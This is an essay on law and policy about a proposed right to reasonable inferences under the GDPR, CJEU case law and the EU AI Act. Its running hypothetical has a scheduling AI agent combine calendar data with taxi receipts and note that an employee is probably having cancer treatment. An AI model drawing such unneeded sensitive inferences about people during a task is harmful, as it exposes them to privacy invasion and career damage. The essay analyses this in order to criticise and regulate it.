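Dana can have the cancer note deleted because it is about her health and her employer has no Article 9 exception for it. But suppose the agent had looked at her Tuesday absences and written "Dana isn't very committed to her job." That could damage her career just as badly, but it isn't special category data, and because it is an opinion, she would struggle to prove it inaccurate. Nothing in the GDPR clearly requires her employer to show that the absences support the conclusion. In 2019 Wachter and Mittelstadt, two researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, proposed a right to reasonable inferences that would require this.

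### The argument for a new right

Wachter and Mittelstadt's first premise is that much of the harm comes from what organisations conclude about people. A bank can tell a rejected applicant that it used her banking records, income and postcode, but its decision depended on the conclusion that she is not a reliable borrower, which nobody can confirm or refute at the time. People also can't foresee such conclusions. Researchers have predicted Parkinson's disease from the way people use a search engine, and Wachter and Mittelstadt worry that people who expect such inferences will censor themselves.

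The second premise is that data protection law controls the data that goes into an analysis better than the conclusions that come out. Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data, because companies can more easily invoke their own interests against a request to see, correct or delete them. The law also bases protection mainly on what the data was like when it was collected, including whether it identified anyone. But a company can build a profile from anonymous data, or from other people's data, and apply it to someone later. In one example, a shopping trolley suggests products based on its contents and how fast the customer is pushing it, without needing the customer's identity.

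The third premise concerns the CJEU's rulings in *YS and Others* and the exam case, which left the quality of assessments to other laws. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that this made sense in those cases, because immigration decisions and exams have their own appeal procedures, and it would be odd for a data protection authority to rule on either. Few comparable procedures exist for decisions by private companies. Discrimination law limits how a bank may judge applicants, but otherwise the bank can largely choose its own method.

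Finally, they argue that a right to contest a decision achieves little without a standard that the decision could violate. An applicant can learn from an explanation how the bank reached its conclusion, but not whether the conclusion was justified. They therefore want the law to set a standard for the inference itself, and describe the result as a "right on how to be seen".

The second premise is weaker now than it was in 2019. The CJEU has since applied Article 9 to sensitive inferences whether or not they are correct, and has required companies to explain automated decisions properly. Those judgments cover the cancer note fairly well. But none of them requires a company to show that its conclusion follows from its data, so the premise still holds for an inference like "Dana isn't very committed to her job." Darapaneni and colleagues find similar gaps elsewhere. The Indian Supreme Court's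 reasoning on privacy extends to inferred traits in principle, but no Indian statute addresses inference as such. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates how companies use certain inferences, but not whether they may make them.

### Which inferences would the right cover?

The right would apply to "high-risk" inferences from large-scale data analysis. An inference could qualify if it invades someone's privacy or damages their reputation, or is very likely to. It could also qualify if it is a hard-to-verify prediction or opinion that an organisation uses for an important decision. An important decision is one with legal or similarly significant effects, as in Article 22 of the GDPR, but it need not be fully automated.

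Wachter and Mittelstadt leave open whether an inference should have to meet both conditions. A short summary they published in 2018 joins the two with "and", while most of the article uses "or". If one condition is enough, the cancer note about Dana qualifies because it invades her privacy. If both are necessary, it probably doesn't, because somebody could check whether she has cancer, and arranging cover for her Tuesdays is not an important decision. Wachter and Mittelstadt suspect that requiring both would set the threshold too high, and Dana's case suggests they are right.

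### What would the organisation have to justify?

Before using high-risk inferences at scale, an organisation would have to explain why the data is an ethically acceptable basis for them, why the inferences are relevant and ethically acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. A bank, for example, couldn't justify using applicants' Facebook friends just by showing that friends predict defaults. The organisation would also have to disclose any data it uses as a stand-in for sensitive traits, and any link people wouldn't expect, such as judging creditworthiness by how someone clicks through a website.

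German law has imposed similar requirements on credit scoring. From 2010, it required a scientifically sound method, relevant data and lawful sources. A lender could not base a score on an address alone, and had to tell people if it used their address at all. Germany replaced these rules with similar ones in 2018.

The table fills in the justification for the cancer note and for a bank's prediction about a loan applicant.

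| Question | "Dana is probably having cancer treatment" | "This applicant will probably default within five years" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the data an acceptable basis? | The calendar may be. She submitted the taxi receipts to get her money back, and had no reason to expect a scheduling tool to read them | Income and repayment history are. A postcode can stand in for ethnicity, so the bank would need a good reason to use it |
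| Is the inference relevant? | No, because planning cover requires knowing when she is away, not why | Yes for the loan, but not if the bank passes it to an employer |
| Are the data and method reliable? | Nobody has tested how often such notes are right, and the records fit a visitor as well as a patient | The bank can compare old predictions with what borrowers did, but only for people it lent to |
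| What could the person say afterwards? | That she isn't the patient, or that her health is none of her employer's business | That a missed payment was the bank's mistake, or that her income has risen |

The employer could not justify the note on any of the three grounds. The bank could probably justify its prediction if it dropped the postcode, but the justification would show only that its method works for applicants as a group. If the bank refuses everyone with a poor score, it never finds out how many would have repaid.

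A person could challenge an inference after an organisation makes it, by objecting that it is inaccurate or unreasonable and supplying further information. If the inference concerns a checkable fact, such as whether Jessie owns her home, the organisation will usually want to correct a mistake. If it is a prediction, such as that Jade will default on a loan, the organisation can listen to her and keep its view. Wachter and Mittelstadt intend this, because they don't want to transfer decisions from companies to the people concerned. It is a large concession, since a bank could comply by listening to every applicant and never changing its mind. Jade would still be better off than now, because she could compare her treatment with the justification the bank had already given.

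### Would the existing duties be enough?

Article 5 of the GDPR already requires companies to process personal data fairly, keep it accurate, specify a purpose for it, and use no more than that purpose needs. Critics could say that regulators should enforce these duties before legislators add another. Wachter and Mittelstadt reply that the GDPR doesn't define fairness and mentions it only together with lawfulness and transparency. Regulators have connected fairness to what people reasonably expect, but people can come to expect practices that aren't justified. Companies also choose their own purposes and often describe them vaguely, and the duties of accuracy and relevance seem to apply only to the input data, not to the inferences drawn from it.

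In 2024, a task force of European regulators rejected part of that last claim, concluding that the duty of accuracy covers what a language model generates. The critics are mostly right about Dana's case. Her employer broke the rule on unnecessary data and Article 9 as soon as the agent wrote the note, so a further right would add little.

The bank, by contrast, could use accurate data for a clear purpose, with a lawful basis, and still draw a poor conclusion. In *From Defense to Advocacy*, Wei, Carney and colleagues (2026) use the term "accuracy trap" for the problem that people can correct facts about themselves but not the conclusions an organisation draws from them. Even Minnesota's right to question the result of profiling leads to a new decision only if the underlying data was wrong.

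### Trade secrets and the freedom to judge people

Wachter and Mittelstadt regard trade secrets as a serious obstacle. An EU directive protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This could include customer profiles, forecasts and the inferences themselves. The law has moved in their favour here too. The CJEU held in Dun & Bradstreet that a regulator or court must weigh a claim of secrecy case by case. The kind of justification they want would also rarely need to reveal a formula. A bank, for example, can explain why repayment history is relevant without publishing how much weight it gives that history.

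Other critics object to the standard itself. The *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals (2020)*, a submission on reforming Canada's privacy law, argues that "reasonable" may be a subjective test and that companies should be free to make business inferences, even unreasonable ones, as long as they don't violate people's rights. It instead proposes a right to negotiate with a human, which would require a company to explain itself well enough for the negotiation to be meaningful. Such a right would help a customer who can take their business elsewhere more than an employee like Dana, who has little to bargain with.

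Courts apply vague standards such as "reasonable" all the time, so subjectivity alone isn't a strong objection. The objection about freedom is stronger. People form unfair opinions of each other every day, and no law makes a manager justify a private suspicion that Dana is lazy. Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that their right would have to be balanced against freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. A US version would face a harder test, because the Supreme Court said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating information counts as speech. The right is easiest to defend when an organisation uses an inference to decide about someone's loan or job. It is harder to defend when an inference is invasive but nobody has used it, a case that Wachter and Mittelstadt's first condition would cover.

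### Can anyone verify a prediction?

Nobody can show today whether a loan applicant will default in 2030. Wachter and Mittelstadt see this as a reason to require a justification for the prediction, because the applicant can still argue that the data was irrelevant or the method unreliable.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) develop this reply in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They would judge a claim by its grounds, because a forecast's outcome doesn't settle whether it was well founded. They ask whether the system measures what the organisation says it measures, whether the evidence supports the interpretation, and whether it still does so for the people and setting where the organisation uses it. In their example, a hiring model accurately predicts how long people stay in a job, and an employer rejects an applicant because it treats her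 low score as a sign that she lacks diligence. But people also leave jobs because of bad working conditions or better offers, so the model's accuracy is no evidence about diligence. Concluding from Dana's absences that she "isn't very committed to her job" is the same kind of unsupported inference.

They also show why collecting more data of the same kind may not help. Let o be everything the employer's records contain about Dana and z the hidden reason for her hospital trips. Any model of the two has the form

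p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

where p(o) is how likely the records are and q(z | o) is how likely each reason is, given those records. The employer could know p(o) perfectly and still have no way to choose q. One model might make Dana the patient with a probability of 0.9 and another with a probability of 0.1, and both would fit her calendar and receipts exactly. Another year of Tuesdays wouldn't settle it. The employer would need evidence of another kind, such as the share of weekly hospital visitors who are patients, and a reason to think Dana is typical of them.

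Under their proposal, an institution would write a "Validity Case" for each claim it uses in a consequential decision, stating the claim, the evidence for it, the uses the evidence supports, and the remedy if the evidence fails. If the evidence did fail, the institution might have to narrow the use, find more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions. People would not have to disprove claims about their character. This is stricter than Wachter and Mittelstadt's challenge, because an unsupported claim would lose its force even if the company was not persuaded. Mukundan and colleagues derive the duty from the Indian Supreme Court's 2017 privacy judgment, *Puttaswamy*, and concede that the legal route would differ between sectors. Writing a case for every consequential claim would also be expensive, although a large lender already does much of this work when it tests its models.

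### Inferences that are correct and still wrong to make

The cancer note would harm Dana even if it were correct, so a rule about reliability alone wouldn't protect her. Such a rule would favour the most invasive systems, as long as they were reliable. Wachter and Mittelstadt try to prevent this with their other two requirements. For instance, they doubt that a company could justify inferring a gambling or alcohol addiction to target advertising, however accurate the inference.

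That leaves the question of who decides which inferences are acceptable. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, ask whose interests the standards for AI inferences reflect and what gives those standards authority. They would judge inferences, like disclosures, by contextual integrity. By that test, an oncologist may infer that Dana has cancer but her manager may not, even if the manager's inference would be just as accurate. Chesterman (2026), in *AI companions are coming*, suggests that regulators ask whether a system drew sensitive inferences, whether it needed them, and whether it used them to shape the user's behaviour. The first two questions are fairly easy to answer for a scheduling agent, which doesn't need to know anyone's diagnosis.

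Wachter and Mittelstadt suggest that companies could weigh privacy against benefit as part of the impact assessments the GDPR already requires, with outside review so that they don't decide alone. They also expect the standards to differ by sector. This is sensible, but most of the work of setting those standards remains, and people disagree about, say, whether an insurer may infer a customer's drinking from their shopping. The right would at least force companies to state their position before regulators and customers had to respond.

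Engelmann and Nissenbaum also warn against believing that AI can infer everything from everything. They use "conceptual overfitting" to mean forcing a complex concept to fit whatever data is convenient. A regulator who assumes that software can detect commitment from a calendar will worry only about privacy, and may not ask whether the software can really do so.

### Agents that don't plan their inferences

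The proposal fits the bank much better than the agent. The bank chose to predict defaults, picked its data and can test the results, so it can write all three justifications beforehand. Dana's employer, however, never chose to infer illness. Wachter and Mittelstadt also require the justification only before an organisation uses an inference "at scale", so that researchers can experiment first. An agent may write thousands of notes, each containing a different one-off inference, so the employer could plausibly say that it never inferred illness at scale.

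The duty could apply to kinds of inferences instead. Dana's employer might justify a list of permitted notes, covering when people are available and which shifts they prefer, and have its software block or delete everything else. Any other inference would count as unreasonable by default, and the employer couldn't defend the cancer note by saying that nobody had planned it. But the list would be hard to enforce, because software would have to recognise forbidden inferences in free text, and a note such as "Cover recommended while her situation continues" can reflect an inference about health without mentioning it.

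The question about data sources needs no change, because the employer decides which systems to connect before the agent writes anything. If the employer had had to explain why a scheduling tool needs taxi receipts, the note would probably never have been written. Reliability is the hardest to justify in advance. An employer could have people check a sample of the agent's notes, as Liu and Zhao did for 400 of them, and publish the share that lacked support. That result might not hold for long, though. Mukundan and colleagues point out that nobody can define the range of inputs an open-ended language model will receive, so an average test score doesn't guarantee how it will perform in use. They suggest that regulators require companies to limit use explicitly to the tasks, tools and model versions for which they have evidence. An agent's vendor would then need to repeat the tests whenever it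 replaced the underlying model or connected a new data source.

### Regulating relationships, predictions or users' own tools

Several scholars think an individual right is the wrong remedy, or at least not enough. Solow-Niederman wants privacy law to manage relationships between organisations. She describes a triangle of people, organisations that collect data, and organisations with the means to draw inferences from it. The law has concentrated on the link between people and collectors and neglected how much the two kinds of organisation depend on each other.

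In Dana's case the employer has the records, while the vendor and the model provider let it analyze them together. A regulator following this approach might, for example, require the contract between employer and vendor to keep expenses and scheduling separate in the product unless the customer justifies combining them. One such rule could protect the staff of every customer, including those who never suspect anything. It would do less for someone who already has a damaging note on file, so it works better as an addition to individual rights than as a replacement.

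The German philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff proposed the concept of predictive privacy. He says an organisation violates it by using data about many other people to predict sensitive information about someone without their knowledge or against their will, if the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. For example, a company can train a model on the health records of people who agreed to share them, then use it to predict illness in someone who refused. Mühlhoff therefore treats predictive privacy as a collective good that individual consent can't protect. With the lawyer Hannah Ruschemeier, he has argued for limiting the purposes for which companies may use a trained model.

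His idea addresses a gap that Wachter and Mittelstadt also identify, which is that people have no data protection rights over a profile until somebody applies it to them. It would work well for a model trained to detect one illness. It is harder to apply to a general language model, which learns from large amounts of ordinary text that regular hospital trips can mean serious illness. That link is also useful to a doctor or a novelist, so a limit on purposes would have to apply to the products that companies build on the model.

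Wei and colleagues propose a Privacy Advocacy Agent that would run on a person's device and simulate what others could infer from their data. It is meant to address what organisations know about a person but the person doesn't, which they describe as a growing "Blind Spot". One program would play an attacker who asks questions about the user, and another would try to answer them from what the user had shared or planned to share. The user could then withhold data, add information to correct a bad impression, or share the data anyway. People would decide whether they wanted to be seen in a certain way because of a piece of data, as well as whether to share it.

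This is a design idea that they haven't built or tested. The agent would show what an organisation could infer, not what it has inferred, so Dana would still need her right of access to find the note. It might have warned her before she submitted a fourth taxi receipt for the same hospital. But she could have acted on the warning only by paying for her own taxis, and her employer would still have had the calendar. To produce the warning, her device would also have had to make the guess about her health that she wanted nobody to make.

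Wei and colleagues admit that users with little technical experience might benefit least, that others could feel safer than they are, and that organisations could respond by changing their methods. They also say they do not aim to shift responsibility for preventing harm onto individuals, but an employer might well tell staff to use such a tool instead of fixing its own agent. The proposal suits shoppers and social media users, who have some choice about what to share, better than employees or patients.

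### The inferences that the AI Act bans

Legislators can also ban organisations from making certain inferences or from using them in certain ways. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has done this since February 2025. The table lists the relevant bans as they appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up version of the act.

| Ban | What companies may not do | What the ban leaves out |
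|---|---|---|
| Social scoring, Article 5(1)(c) | Rate people over time by their social behaviour or their "known, inferred or predicted" characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or happens in an unrelated context | Scores with proportionate effects in the same context |
| Crime prediction, 5(1)(d) | Predict that someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone | Software that helps a person assess verifiable facts linked to a crime |
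| Emotions, 5(1)(f) | Infer people's emotions in workplaces or education | Medical and safety purposes |
| Biometric categorisation, 5(1)(g) | Use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Health, and certain labelling, filtering and law enforcement uses |

These bans rest on different grounds. An employer can't defend software that reads emotions from faces by proving that it works, because the purpose is forbidden. The ban on crime prediction limits the evidence, since a prediction can't be based only on a personality profile. The ban on social scoring allows the inference but limits its consequences. In effect, legislators have answered some of Wachter and Mittelstadt's questions about acceptable data and uses instead of leaving them to each company.

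The ban on inferring emotions seems to apply only to inferences from biometric data, though its text doesn't mention such data. Read literally, it would also cover an agent that reads Dana's emails and notes that she seems resentful. But the act's preamble justifies the ban by citing the weak scientific basis of systems that infer emotions from biometric data, and the act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that uses such data. Mukundan and colleagues therefore read the ban as limited to biometrics, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines limit it in the same way. Software that judged Dana's mood by her voice in a video call would probably be illegal, while software that judged it by her emails would not fall under the ban, though an employee might not see much difference.

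The cancer note falls outside both of these bans. An illness isn't an emotion, the agent used no biometric data, and the biometric ban's list of traits doesn't include health. Software that diagnosed staff from their faces would not break that ban either, though it would still need an Article 9 exception under the GDPR. The ban on social scoring comes closest to Dana's situation. If a staffing agency gave her a low rating that reflected a guess about her illness, and she lost most of her shifts as a result, she could argue that this was disproportionate to anything she had done. Whether "social behaviour" includes taking Tuesdays off is untested.

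The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change these four bans. The official text on EUR-Lex adds bans on sexual images of people who haven't consented and on child sexual abuse material. These have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

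Those postponed duties are the closest thing in EU law to a justification in advance. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their assumptions about what their data measures and represents, test for accuracy, and give the organisations that use the systems enough information to interpret the results. High-risk systems include software that allocates work based on people's behaviour or personal traits, which could cover Dana's scheduling agent. Its vendor would then have to consider whether a weekly taxi to a hospital indicates anything about an employee's availability.
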